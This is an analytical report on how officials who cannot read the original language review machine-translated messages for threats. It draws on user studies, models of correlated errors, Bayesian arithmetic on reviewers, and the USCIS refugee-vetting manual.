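*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which 45 online participants listened to French passages, read English machine translations, and chose which sentences, if any, to have professionally translated. A program then used the resulting text to answer a question. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each professional translation ordered. Participants lost six points if they missed an error that made the program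 answer wrongly.

Eleven of the 16 passages contained such an error. Accepting every machine translation would have scored −6, and ordering new translations of all of them would have scored zero. The 13 participants with only basic French averaged 38.5, better than either strategy, while the fluent speakers averaged 57.

Participants with fluent or intermediate French improved with practice, but those with basic French did not. They tended to order more sentences, apparently to avoid the penalty, without getting better at finding the ones that mattered. Participants generally learned to spot incomplete or unnatural English, and errors caused by noisy audio or similar-sounding words. They had the most trouble with errors related to the topic. The software did worse on sport than on science, but participants were seldom able to use this difference.

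An agency that warned its officials about mistranslations might get a similar result: they would request translators more often but not choose better when to do so. That would be a problem for most agencies, which don't have plenty of translators. The game probably made frequent requests look more worthwhile than they would be in ordinary work, because most of its passages contained a serious error. It also tested very few people with basic French and used only 16 passages. Officials who had used one system for months might learn more.

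Other experiments come closer to an official's work, but only in some ways. Martindale and Carpuat (2025) tested working intelligence analysts, but had them sort documents and pick out relevant names. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested people who could read the original but not the translation.

If officials can't tell which smooth translations are wrong, they can decide when to call a translator by considering what would happen if they acted on a wrong one. They don't need to know the language to judge this. A sentence that would justify an arrest is worth checking however natural it sounds. But this approach will miss a threat that the software has mistranslated as small talk.

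## Second translations, back-translation and other aids for the reviewer

An agency could help officials who can't judge a translation from its English by showing them a second machine translation, a quality score, marks on likely errors, or a language model's answers about the original. In an experiment with working intelligence analysts, a second translation helped them pick out relevant messages. But no aid significantly improved their judgement of a writer's attitude, which is the task most like recognising a threat. Researchers have tested most of the other aids on people who could read the original but not the translation. Officials can read only the translation, and at least one of those aids is useless to them.

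### The experiment with intelligence analysts

Twenty-six analysts from a US intelligence agency completed Martindale and Carpuat's study. All had at least three months' experience using machine translation to sort foreign texts, and they knew little or no Persian. They read 61 comments from Persian-language news sites, in threads about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS. For each comment, they decided whether it was relevant, which side it concerned (Russia or Ukraine, for instance), and whether the writer was for or against that side. Two Persian-language analysts had answered the same questions from the originals, and their answers served as the standard.

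Every analyst saw a translation from NLLB-200, a free neural system that covers 200 languages. Fourteen of them also saw one from SYSTRAN, a commercial neural system. In half the tasks, all the analysts also saw a translation from Motrans, a rule-based system available across the US intelligence agencies. Motrans translates word by word or phrase by phrase and prints the alternatives when a word is ambiguous, so one Persian word came out as "who/when". The result is hard to read, but Motrans can't produce a sentence that has no basis in the original, as neural systems sometimes do.

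The Persian-language analysts rated translations of 556 comments, including the 61 in the experiment. They found that 49 percent of the translations from both NLLB-200 and Motrans, and 41 percent of those from SYSTRAN, had lost or garbled significant information, which made them potentially misleading. However, Motrans produced the fewest translations that were too poor for a reader to judge relevance, at 11 percent, compared with 13 percent for SYSTRAN and 17 percent for NLLB-200.

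It is easier to recognize a name such as "Hezbollah" than to work out the writer's opinion of it. With NLLB-200 alone, analysts correctly identified who a comment was about nearly 80 percent of the time and the writer's attitude 70.5 percent of the time.

Analysts judged attitude correctly 67.7 percent of the time when the translation was potentially misleading and 72.5 percent of the time when it was good. They misjudged more than a quarter of attitudes even when the translation had kept the main points, so bad translations can't explain most of their mistakes. The comments were short and informal, and a translation can convey the gist of a comment without its sarcasm.

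### How much the extra translations helped

Martindale and Carpuat report the effect of each aid as a change in the odds of a correct answer. Odds of 3:1 mean three right answers for every wrong one, or 75 percent correct. A second neural translation multiplied the odds of a correct relevance judgement by 2.26, and the rule-based translation by 1.52. The table applies these results to a hypothetical analyst who starts at 3:1.

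| Translations on the screen | Odds of a correct relevance judgement | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| One neural | 3:1 | 75 |
| One neural and one rule-based | 4.5:1 | 82 |
| Two neural | 6.8:1 | 87 |
| Two neural and one rule-based | 5.3:1 | 84 |

The 95 percent interval for the second neural translation is 1.37 to 3.74, which would put this analyst between 80 and 92 percent. For the rule-based translation it is 1.02 to 2.26, or 75 to 87 percent, so the true gain could be almost zero.

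If the two aids had helped independently, an analyst with both would have reached odds of about 10:1, or 91 percent. The actual figure was lower than with two neural translations alone, though the difference may be due to chance. A third version presumably exposes few errors that the second does not, and it gives the analyst more to read.

The rule-based translation was most useful for identifying who a comment was about. It multiplied the odds of a correct identification by 1.74 (interval 1.20 to 2.51), while the effect of a second neural translation was too uncertain to judge. Six analysts mentioned using Motrans to spot keywords. In Martindale's HIGH NOON example, where a neural translation had lost the project's code name, a rule-based one might contain "general high/very noon talk", which is awkward but could be noticed by someone who knows the project.

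No aid significantly improved judgements of attitude. The estimates were positive, at 1.58 for the second neural translation and 1.29 for the rule-based one, and a study of 26 people could easily miss a modest benefit. The interval for the rule-based translation ran from 0.93, a slight loss, to 1.77, a useful gain. (The interval printed for the second neural translation does not contain its own estimate, so it must be a misprint.)

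This matters more for threat review than the gains in judging relevance do. An analyst deciding whether a writer admires or despises Hezbollah needs details such as a "not" or a change of tone, and the same details separate a threat from a joke or a complaint. The second translation helped analysts choose which comments to send to a translator, but an official reviewing a single alarming message already knows it is relevant and needs to know what it means.

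Analysts who saw a second neural translation were also more confident, with nearly three times the odds of giving a higher confidence rating. Martindale and Carpuat do not think this was overconfidence, because confident answers were still much more likely to be right. The museum visitors did worse, since their confidence barely depended on the kind of error they saw. But analysts can be surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones and still be too sure of both, and the group with two translations was more confident even after the statistical model adjusted for accuracy. The difference may simply reflect who was in each group, since only 14 analysts saw two neural translations and 12 saw one.

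The gains in relevance would probably be smaller in ordinary work. Martindale and Carpuat chose threads so that every task included at least two comments that NLLB-200 had translated misleadingly but SYSTRAN had translated adequately, and at least two that NLLB-200 had translated misleadingly but Motrans had translated adequately. This was a sensible way to test the aids with few participants. In a random sample, though, the two translations would more often be both right or both wrong, and then the second corrects nothing. The neural systems also predate language models, and better translations would leave fewer errors for a second one to reveal.

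Martindale and Carpuat recommend showing analysts two translations side by side when they sort documents, but advise against letting them report from machine output alone. Analysts would probably welcome the second translation, since 89 percent liked having two neural translations. Sixty-five percent felt safe relying on the pair, while fewer than half felt safe relying on any single system.

### When two translations agree

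If one translation reads "greet them" and another reads "hurt them", at least one is wrong. The official then has good reason to call a language-qualified reader, but still can't tell which translation to believe. Martindale raised this problem while planning the experiment, and illustrated it with a comment that one system translated as "It's not so ridiculous, I'm looking forward to it more." A mock-up of rule-based output for the same comment begins "Analysis very ridiculous without value". The writer seems to have been contemptuous, so an analyst who preferred the more readable version would have got the attitude backwards.

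Agreement between two machine translations is reassuring only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a real threat, and each system translates real threats correctly but turns one harmless message in 1,000 into a threat. With one system, an official who reviews 10,000 messages will see one real threat and about ten false ones, so an apparent threat is real about 9 percent of the time. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, both will turn the same harmless message into a threat only once in a million messages, and a threat that appears in both translations is real 99 percent of the time. But if the second system repeats half of the first's mistakes, about five false threats will appear in both translations, and a threat that appears in both is real only 17 percent of the time.

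Language models tend to share mistakes, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On one set of questions, models guessing at random would have agreed a third of the time, but two related Llama models agreed 97 percent of the time. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

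These figures probably overstate the problem for translation. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, often including a deliberately tempting one, whereas software can mistranslate a sentence in many ways. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. They found serious errors in the translations of 150 passages. For 132 of these, they found a serious error in only one model's version, for 17 in two versions, and for one in three versions.

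One translation from this study changed the victim of a threat. In the original, the daughters of the demon Māra promise their father that they will tie up the Buddha and bring him under Māra's power. In the translation, they tell their father "we will bind you". A second translation with "him" in that line would show even a reader with no Pali that something was wrong.

Still, the result is weaker evidence about two strong models than it seems. Grok 4.3 made about 116 of the 169 serious errors, and when one system is much weaker than the others, most errors will be ones that only it makes. Metzger and colleagues also checked only the translations that differed most from three published human translations. This left more than half of the models' translations of the 150 passages unchecked, and some of those may contain the same errors.

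Systems are most likely to make the same error when the message itself contains something easy to mistranslate. *It's Not a Walk in the Park!* (2025) found that both speech and text translation systems often translated Russian and German idioms literally. In the Last Translation Benchmark, every leading system translated two male nurses as women, so an official could have compared any two of the translations without noticing a problem.

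Agencies can reduce the overlap in errors by pairing systems that work differently, rather than two versions of the same model. Martindale and Carpuat, for example, chose two neural systems with different training data. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) found that Google Translate translated 36 percent of idioms on social media literally, while the errors from GPT-4 and GPT-4o were mostly wrong or incomplete meanings. An official who saw both kinds of error would have a chance of noticing a difference.

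### Aids for people who can read the original

Back-translation means translating a translation back into the original language to check whether the meaning has changed. A clerk who writes to a resident in English can have the Spanish version translated back and compare it with the letter. If "bring your documents" comes back as "burn your documents", the clerk can reword the sentence and try again. But the return translation can add an error of its own or correct one that remains in the Spanish version.

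Back-translation reassures people whether or not it improves the translation. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, asked 52 English speakers to fill in Czech or Estonian web forms using translation software. Back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve the translations they submitted. Highlighting words that the software flagged as doubtful did not help either. Across the whole experiment, confidence correlated only weakly (0.14) with translation quality.

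Rewording the English sometimes improved a translation. One writer wanted to say a child was learning English from a television series, but the Czech version called the child an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed the error. An official reading someone else's message can't make that kind of correction.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared back-translation with quality estimation, in which software scores a translation against the original without needing a human translation. The researchers asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions. The physicians decided first without help, then again with either a back-translation or a label, based on the software's score, describing how much of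 the meaning had survived.

The labels led to better decisions overall. On a measure that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones, physicians with labels improved from 11.2 to 19.6, while those with back-translations barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6. But back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors. For one badly translated instruction about antibiotics, 94 percent of the physicians with a back-translation refused to hand it over, compared with 53 percent of those with a label. The software had given its best label to two of the nine translations that bilingual physicians considered a moderate or greater risk to patients.

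Physicians who saw back-translations did worse at judging good translations, so they may have caught more bad ones partly because they rejected more translations overall. That might be acceptable in a hospital with an interpreter nearby, but an intelligence agency that sent every doubtful message to its few linguists would soon have a backlog.

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat tested a wider range of aids. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant read 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, half of which were good enough to share. Participants decided whether each translation was safe to give to a Spanish-speaking neighbour, then decided again with one of four aids:

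- Error highlights marked suspect words in the Spanish and coloured them by severity.
- Written explanations gave a language model's assessment of the translation in under three sentences.
- Back-translations showed what Google Translate produced when it turned the Spanish into English.
- Question-and-answer tables listed questions about the English sentence, with one answer drawn from that sentence and another from the back-translation. Matching and differing answers had different colours.

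| Aid | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Good translations, after (%) | Bad translations, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3 | 64.7 | 75.3 | 54.6 |
| Written explanation | 63.4 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 68.1 |
| Back-translation | 60.3 | 71.6 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9 | 76.5 | 84.8 | 68.7 |

Every aid except error highlights significantly improved decisions. Participants who used the tables had the best final accuracy, but they had also started with the highest. The difference between tables and back-translation was not significant. Even with a table, participants approved nearly a third of the bad translations. Most of the errors were deliberate changes to clean public-health text, which may be easier to find than the natural errors in a translated chat.

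Written explanations misled participants most often. Those who read them changed a right answer to a wrong one in 13 percent of decisions, compared with 7 to 8 percent for back-translations and tables. Yet they rated the explanations just as helpful as the other two aids.

### Which aids work for an official

The neighbours, physicians and form-fillers in these studies all knew what the original said and needed to find out whether the translation matched it. Officials can read only the translation, so they cannot use an aid that depends on knowing what the original said.

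Back-translation does not help an official who can't read the original language. Suppose the software mistranslates an Arabic greeting as "hurt them". If the official translates "hurt them" back into Arabic, they can't read the result, and translating it into English again will probably produce "hurt them". This looks like confirmation, but neither of the new translations used the author's message. Software could compare the back-translated Arabic with the original and report a mismatch, but then the official would be relying on a quality score.

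Error highlights, by contrast, should be easier for an official to use than they were for Ki and colleagues' participants. One participant called them useless because they marked Spanish words without explaining what those words meant. In a message translated from Arabic, the highlights would mark English words, which the official can read. If "hurt" were highlighted, the official could ask a linguist about that word alone.

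Systems that mark translation errors have not been very accurate. Martindale and Carpuat note that the best systems in a 2023 contest for this task had F1 scores below 0.3. A system would score 0.3 if 30 percent of its marks were correct and it found 30 percent of the errors. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe a newer Google system that also labels each error's type and severity. They found it competitive with XCOMET, which produced the highlights that did not significantly help Ki and colleagues' participants.

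Quality scores could in principle help these officials, because the software compares the original with the translation and the official needs to read neither. However, *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on errors in translated farm machinery manuals, cites a test in which even a strong scoring model failed to detect when a negation had been removed or a word replaced by its opposite. Such errors can turn a reassurance into a threat. A low score is therefore a good reason to send a message to a linguist, but a high score is not enough to rule out the need for one.

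An explanation written in English could give an official information that a translation usually leaves out, such as a warning that a word has two meanings. But Ki and colleagues' participants could compare the explanation with an English sentence, while the official, who cannot read the original message, would have to trust the model's account of it.

The question-and-answer table changes most when the reviewer is an official who cannot read the original. *AskQE* (2025), which introduced the method, treats a translation as unreliable if important questions have different answers in the original and the back-translation. For an official, one set of answers would have to come from a second translation into English, as Ki and colleagues explain. For the invented message about collecting Karim from the hospital, the table might answer the question "What will happen to Karim on Friday?" with "They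 will take him out" from one translation and "They will pick him up" from the other.

The table is therefore another way to compare two translations, and it will not reveal an error that both contain. It could still help with long documents. Martindale and Carpuat warn that analysts may find two long translations too hard to compare side by side, and a short list of differing answers would direct them to the relevant passages.

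### Asking a language model about the original

An official can also paste the original into a language model and ask what a phrase means, who is threatening whom, or whether the message could have a harmless meaning. Unlike a translation, the answer can include several possible interpretations and indicate uncertainty. The tests closest to this use suggest that these answers are useful but far from reliable.

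Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, gave language models English sentences with German translations and asked whether each translation had a major error. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of bad translations that the model caught, and FN is the number it missed. FP is the number of good translations that it wrongly rejected, and TN is the number it correctly passed. GPT-4o scored 0.95 on a test set built partly from planted errors, but only 0.33 on an older set with subtler changes of meaning. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 translations had serious errors, a model that caught 50 of them and wrongly rejected 100 good translations would score about 0.33.

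Chopra and colleagues raised the smaller GPT-4o mini's score on the harder set from 0.30 to 0.51 by training it further on about 170,000 labelled translations. GPT-4o scored 0.41 with an improved prompt, and taking the majority of three answers raised this only to 0.42. Current models are stronger than GPT-4o, but English and German are among the easiest languages for them.

In less common languages, a model may understand a translation better than the original. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested how accurately models judged claims in Romanian and Greek. A Llama model was right 18 percent of the time in Romanian and 51 percent when software had first translated the material into English. In Greek, its accuracy rose from 25 to 64 percent with translation. A Qwen model gained 8 points in Romanian and 4 in Greek. Neither language is obscure,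 so a weak model may answer an official's question about a Tigrinya message less accurately from the original than from a flawed translation.

Language models can misunderstand even simple sentences. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Grok-3 in 12 languages with questions about who had done what to whom, such as whether Mary deceived Lucy or Lucy deceived Mary. The models understood some languages better than others. The 12 languages included Arabic and Turkish but not Persian, Pashto or Somali.

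Stronger models given more information do better. Metzger and colleagues had three language models judge translations of the Pali passages by majority vote. None of the three had produced the translations. In a sample of 300 that one of the researchers had also judged, the panel rated 10 of the 15 serious errors as serious and the other five as minor. An official who called a linguist whenever the panel reported an error would therefore have caught all 15. But the panel was given three expert human translations of every passage, which an official reviewing messages on a seized phone would not have.

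How the official asks probably matters too. A model that is shown the alarming translation, or told that the message is part of a terrorism investigation, may favour the violent reading. It would be safer to give a different model only the original and the surrounding conversation, and ask for every plausible meaning. Telling it to watch for traps won't help much, since models in the Last Translation Benchmark usually failed to find them.

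Software can also check messages that nobody has flagged, which linguists rarely have time to do. An agency could run two translation systems over all 180,000 messages in a search warrant return and have a language model list the messages whose translations differ in meaning. If 2 percent differed, linguists would have 3,600 messages to check. The list would include some threats that only one system had translated as small talk, but it would omit any that both had.

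## Why a second reviewer of the same translation adds little

Asking a second official to confirm each flag before anyone acts on it does almost nothing about translation errors if both officials read the same translation. The second official may notice that the first misread a sentence, but neither can tell that the software mistranslated a word.

### How a review changes the odds

Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, shows how much a review is worth:

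odds after review = odds before review × likelihood ratio of the review

The odds are the number of flagged messages that are real threats divided by the number that are not. A reviewer's likelihood ratio is the share of real threats they confirm divided by the share of false ones they confirm. A reviewer who confirms 80 percent of real threats and 20 percent of false ones has a ratio of 4, so their confirmation multiplies the odds by 4. If they confirmed both equally often, the ratio would be 1 and their confirmation would not change the odds.

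When the software has created the apparent threat, a reviewer who sees only the translation is about as likely to confirm it as to confirm a real one (a ratio close to 1), because "I will hurt them" looks the same whether or not the author wrote it. Being stricter doesn't help, since an official who rejects half of the flags will also reject about half of the real threats.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agency has 100,000 messages, of which 10 are real threats. The translation software makes 1 in 1,000 harmless messages look threatening, which gives about 100 false threats, and it keeps the meaning of 9 of the 10 real threats. The agency flags every message that looks threatening, so it flags about 109, of which about 8 percent are real threats.

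A second reviewer of the same translations confirms 95 percent of the real threats and 95 percent of the false ones. About 95 false threats and 8 or 9 real ones remain, so the share that are real is still 8 percent. Suppose a language-qualified reader checks the originals, confirming 95 percent of the real threats and rejecting 95 percent of the false ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. About five false threats then remain with the 8 or 9 real ones, and the share that are real rises to 63 percent.

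The table repeats the calculation for software that makes fewer such errors and for a poorly served dialect in which it makes more.

| Harmless messages that look threatening | Flags | Real, before review (%) | Real, after a reviewer of the translation (%) | Real, after a language-qualified reader (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 19 | 47 | 47 | 94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 109 | 8 | 8 | 63 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,009 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 15 |

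For the dialect that machine translation handles poorly, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged messages is a real threat. Even the language-qualified reader's confirmation isn't enough to act on in this case, because that reader wrongly confirms about 50 of the 1,000 false threats.

A second reviewer of the same translation adds nothing in any row, though published tests don't show which row best matches a real agency.

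### Third and fourth readers

Having more officials review the same translation doesn't change the share of apparent threats that are real. If four officials in turn each confirm 95 percent of the threats that reach them, about 81 of the 100 false threats and 7 of the 9 real ones remain. The share is still 8 percent, but the agency has dismissed one or two real threats.

Extra opinions on the same translation add little, even though juries and expert panels rest on the idea that a group judges better than one person. The mathematical basis for that idea is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right.

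Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, changed one assumption by having all jurors interpret a single body of evidence, which may be misleading. As the jury grows, its majority gets closer to what an ideal interpreter would conclude from that evidence, but no closer to the truth than that. In their example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and adding jurors who look at the same hair will not clear that person.

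In the illustrative example, every reviewer reads the same translation, which is misleading for 1 in 1,000 harmless messages and 1 in 10 threats. Even a very large panel would therefore be right about at most 99.9 percent of harmless messages. The remaining 0.1 percent are the 100 harmless messages that look like threats in translation.

Extra readers do help with mistakes they can see. Suppose the flagging tool also flags 200 jokes and song lyrics that the software has translated correctly, and each reader rejects 80 percent of these while still confirming 95 percent of everything else. Before review, about 3 percent of the 309 flags are real. After one reader the share is 6 percent, and after two it is nearly 8 percent. More readers cannot raise it above 8.3 percent, which is the share with all the jokes and lyrics removed.

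An agency that saw these figures would probably conclude, in a sense rightly, that its review was working, even though mistranslations would have grown from a third of the false flags to about nine-tenths. As officials get better at recognising jokes, a larger share of their remaining mistakes will come from the software.

The file would also show two human approvals. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but have lost much of their substance. It recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently. A reviewer who cannot read the original language may have the expertise, time and authority but lack the evidence.

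When some contract workers reviewing Facebook posts in Manila came across possible hate speech in a language they didn't understand, they reported that they didn't know the language and left the decision to Facebook, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). This was a better approach because, although it didn't settle whether the post was hate speech, it recorded that nobody had read it.

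### Errors that separate checkers share

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Separate checkers can fail together even when they haven't been given the same faulty input. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs to the same specification without discussing the work. The programs decided whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million test cases.

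The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed. In 1,255 cases, however, at least two programs failed on the same input. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. Some programmers had made the same mistake in geometry. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, they tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

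The experiment used small programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warn that other applications may give different results. But it shows that people working separately can make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Two reviewers of one translation are in a worse position than those programmers, who had correct data and a carefully checked specification, because the translation they both rely on may be wrong.

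*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar point about using one AI model to review another's code. It argues that models from different companies share fewer errors, but that without a separate statement of what the code is supposed to do, the reviewer can only compare code with code. For a translation, the original message serves as that statement. A second official with a different background may reduce careless mistakes, but neither official can read the original to check the translation against it.

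When reviewers who cannot read the original agree on what a translation says, their agreement only shows that the English is clear. In other settings, strong agreement can be a sign of error. *Too good to be true* (2016) models witnesses who pick a suspect from a police line-up. Witnesses often make mistakes, so a long run of identical answers suggests that the line-up is biased. If even 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased towards the suspect, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Agreement between reviewers is not suspicious in this way, because they should all agree on what a clear English sentence says.

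### When photographs and conversations help

A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is too pessimistic because officials rarely see only a translated sentence. They may also have photographs, the author's profile and the rest of the conversation. Any of these can distinguish real threats from false ones if it appears more often with one than the other.

Suppose the translation reads "We will destroy them on Friday", and the author's profile shows a football team with a match that day. Few people planning an attack have such a profile, so it should considerably lower the odds that the message is a threat. A reply can also help. If somebody answers an apparent threat with "Thank you, you too", the original message was probably a greeting.

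If such clues let a reviewer reject half of the false threats while still confirming 95 percent of the real ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.9. In the illustrative example, the share of real threats among confirmed flags rises from 8 to 15 percent. That improvement is well worth having, but 15 percent is still far below the 63 percent that a language-qualified reader achieves.

Context can correct a mistranslation when it doesn't depend on the same software and the reviewer is willing to treat it as evidence that the message is not a threat. It reinforces the error when the reviewer interprets it to fit the translation, or when it is just as common among harmless people, as the bulldozer was among men on building sites.

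Conversations are especially likely to mislead reviewers because the same software has usually translated every message. *Challenges in Translation of Emotions in Multilingual User-Generated Content* (2021) found that translation software often missed negation in Arabic dialects, which may be only a letter added to a word. It describes a tweet whose anger at a terrorist attack became sympathy in translation. An official who sensibly checks the writer's other posts for sympathy with terrorists may find several condemnations that the software has turned into praise, if the writer writes "not" the same way each time.

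To the official, one error would then look like a pattern of behaviour. In the illustrative example, if each of six further posts seemed to double the odds of a real threat, the apparent chance of one would rise from 8 to 85 percent. If all six posts contained the same mistranslated word, the true chance may have hardly changed.

Facts about a person can have this effect too, even on experts who can examine the evidence. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, three FBI examiners matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, and a fourth examiner appointed by a court agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in jail before the FBI withdrew the match, after Spanish police identified the print as an Algerian man's. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2006 that the two men's prints were extraordinarily similar, but also that the examiners had used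 circular reasoning, letting clear details in Mayfield's prints suggest features in the blurred one that weren't there.

A reviewer who has just read "hurt them" can also see menace in a photograph of someone who would otherwise appear to be squinting into the sun.

The FBI examiners knew nothing about Mayfield's religion or background when they made the match. They later learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, though neither fact had any bearing on whose finger had touched the bag. The inspector general concluded that the laboratory stood by the match after the Spanish police disagreed mainly because the prints were similar and the laboratory was overconfident, but that what the examiners had learned about Mayfield probably contributed.

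### Keeping the language-qualified reader independent

The 63 percent in the illustrative example depends on the language-qualified reader judging the original independently. A reader who sees the alarming translation first may look for an interpretation of the original that fits it. If this reduces the share of false threats they reject from 95 to 70 percent, their likelihood ratio drops from 19 to about 3, and only 22 percent of the flags they confirm are real.

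I know of no direct test on linguists who review threats, but research in medicine suggests that the order matters.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which a language model and a clinician each diagnosed the same patients. In a sample of 58 cases, the model listed every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48 percent of the time when it answered second, and 3 percent when it answered first. Another trial cited in the paper suggests that people are suggestible too. Physicians who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI.

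Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's. A panel that reviewed the Mayfield case for the FBI similarly recommended that verifiers work without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. According to the Justice Department OIG's account, knowledge of that conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. An agency could do the same by giving the linguist the original message and the surrounding conversation first, and the machine translation only after the linguist has written down what the message means.

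Hiding the first official's conclusion from a second reviewer would keep the first from influencing the second, but both would still be reading the same translation errors.

Agencies could measure all this. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals compare clinicians' and models' errors case by case and count how often both are wrong together. In their worked example, clinicians err in 9.5 percent of cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7 percent of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5 percent, about twice as many. An agency could mix old messages that linguists have already interpreted into its officials' ordinary work, then compare how often the officials confirm real threats and how often they confirm messages that seem threatening only because they were mistranslated. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood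 ratio of the agency's own review.

### Threats that never reach a reviewer

In the illustrative example, the software translated the tenth threat as something harmless. The message was therefore not flagged, so even an excellent linguist at the review step will not see it.

Reuters found a Burmese Facebook post that used a slur for the Rohingya minority and urged people to kill them all. Facebook's English translation was "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation may not have hidden the post from that system. But an official searching the English text for threats would have had no reason to flag the post.

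Older research suggests that translation removes strong language more often than it adds it. In a study by Mohammad and colleagues, readers' judgements of sentiment matched the original Levantine posts 71 percent of the time with human translations and 57 percent with machine translations. A bilingual judge then examined machine-translated posts whose sentiment readers had got wrong, 100 from each of two collections. Sentiment words had vanished or become neutral in 58 posts from one collection and 80 from the other. The software had added such words in only one post from each.

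These posts were not a random sample, and the software predates neural translation, which is more likely to add content that isn't in the original. *Is it Great or Terrible?* (Saadany and Orăsan, 2020) found that Google Translate made errors in both directions when translating Arabic book reviews into English, making some opinions neutral and reversing others. False threats can outnumber lost ones even if software is much more likely to lose a threat than to create one, because far more messages are harmless.

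A linguist who read a random 1,000 of the roughly 99,900 unflagged messages in the example would have about a 1 percent chance of finding the lost threat. Software that flags messages in the original language has a better chance, though it isn't always better than software that flags translations. *Translate, then Detect* found that, for 13 of 16 languages, classifying English translations detected toxic language better than classifying the originals with software trained on a different kind of text. The advantage was smaller for languages with less text online and for poorer translations, so an agency has most reason to use both methods in those cases.

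## Translation tools in refugee and visa vetting

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) has given officers who vet refugees written instructions to paste foreign-language social media posts into free online translators and to decide for themselves when to ask for a human translator. The agency had tried automatic translation in its own pilots and found it inadequate. American immigration agencies now have newer tools with built-in translation. The public descriptions of these tools include no requirement that a speaker of the language confirm an alarming post before it counts against an applicant.

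### The manual for refugee officers

In an internal manual, USCIS calls the free services of Google, Yahoo, Bing and other search engines "the most efficient approach" to foreign-language content, and gives step-by-step instructions for using Google Translate. The International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid group, obtained the manual through a public records request and shared it with the news organisation ProPublica, which reported on it in 2019. Google advises that its service is not "intended to replace human translators".

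USCIS concedes in the manual that these services may "occasionally" be inadequate for dialect or colloquial language. That seems to understate the problem, since people mostly write colloquially on social media. Each officer decides whether to request an expert translation.

The manual covers only "follow-to-join" refugees, whose spouse or parent already has refugee status in the United States, so a wrong refusal keeps a family apart. The country admitted 1,679 follow-to-join refugees in 2017, about 3 percent of its refugee admissions that year.

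USCIS blacked out a large part of the manual. The document has no date, but the agency released it in response to a request for records created on or after 23 October 2017. USCIS did not answer ProPublica's questions about when officers had started using the manual, whether they still did, or whether they vetted other refugees in the same way. The agency carried out 11,740 social media screenings in the 2018 fiscal year, but has not published how many involved foreign-language posts.

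### Deciding when to ask for a translator

The manual's only safeguard is to rely on officers to recognise when a translation is inadequate. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told ProPublica that an officer who isn't fluent in the language is unlikely to know when a post needs another look. An officer who knows none of the language can't recognise dialect or slang in the original, and has no reason to ask for help unless the English looks strange.

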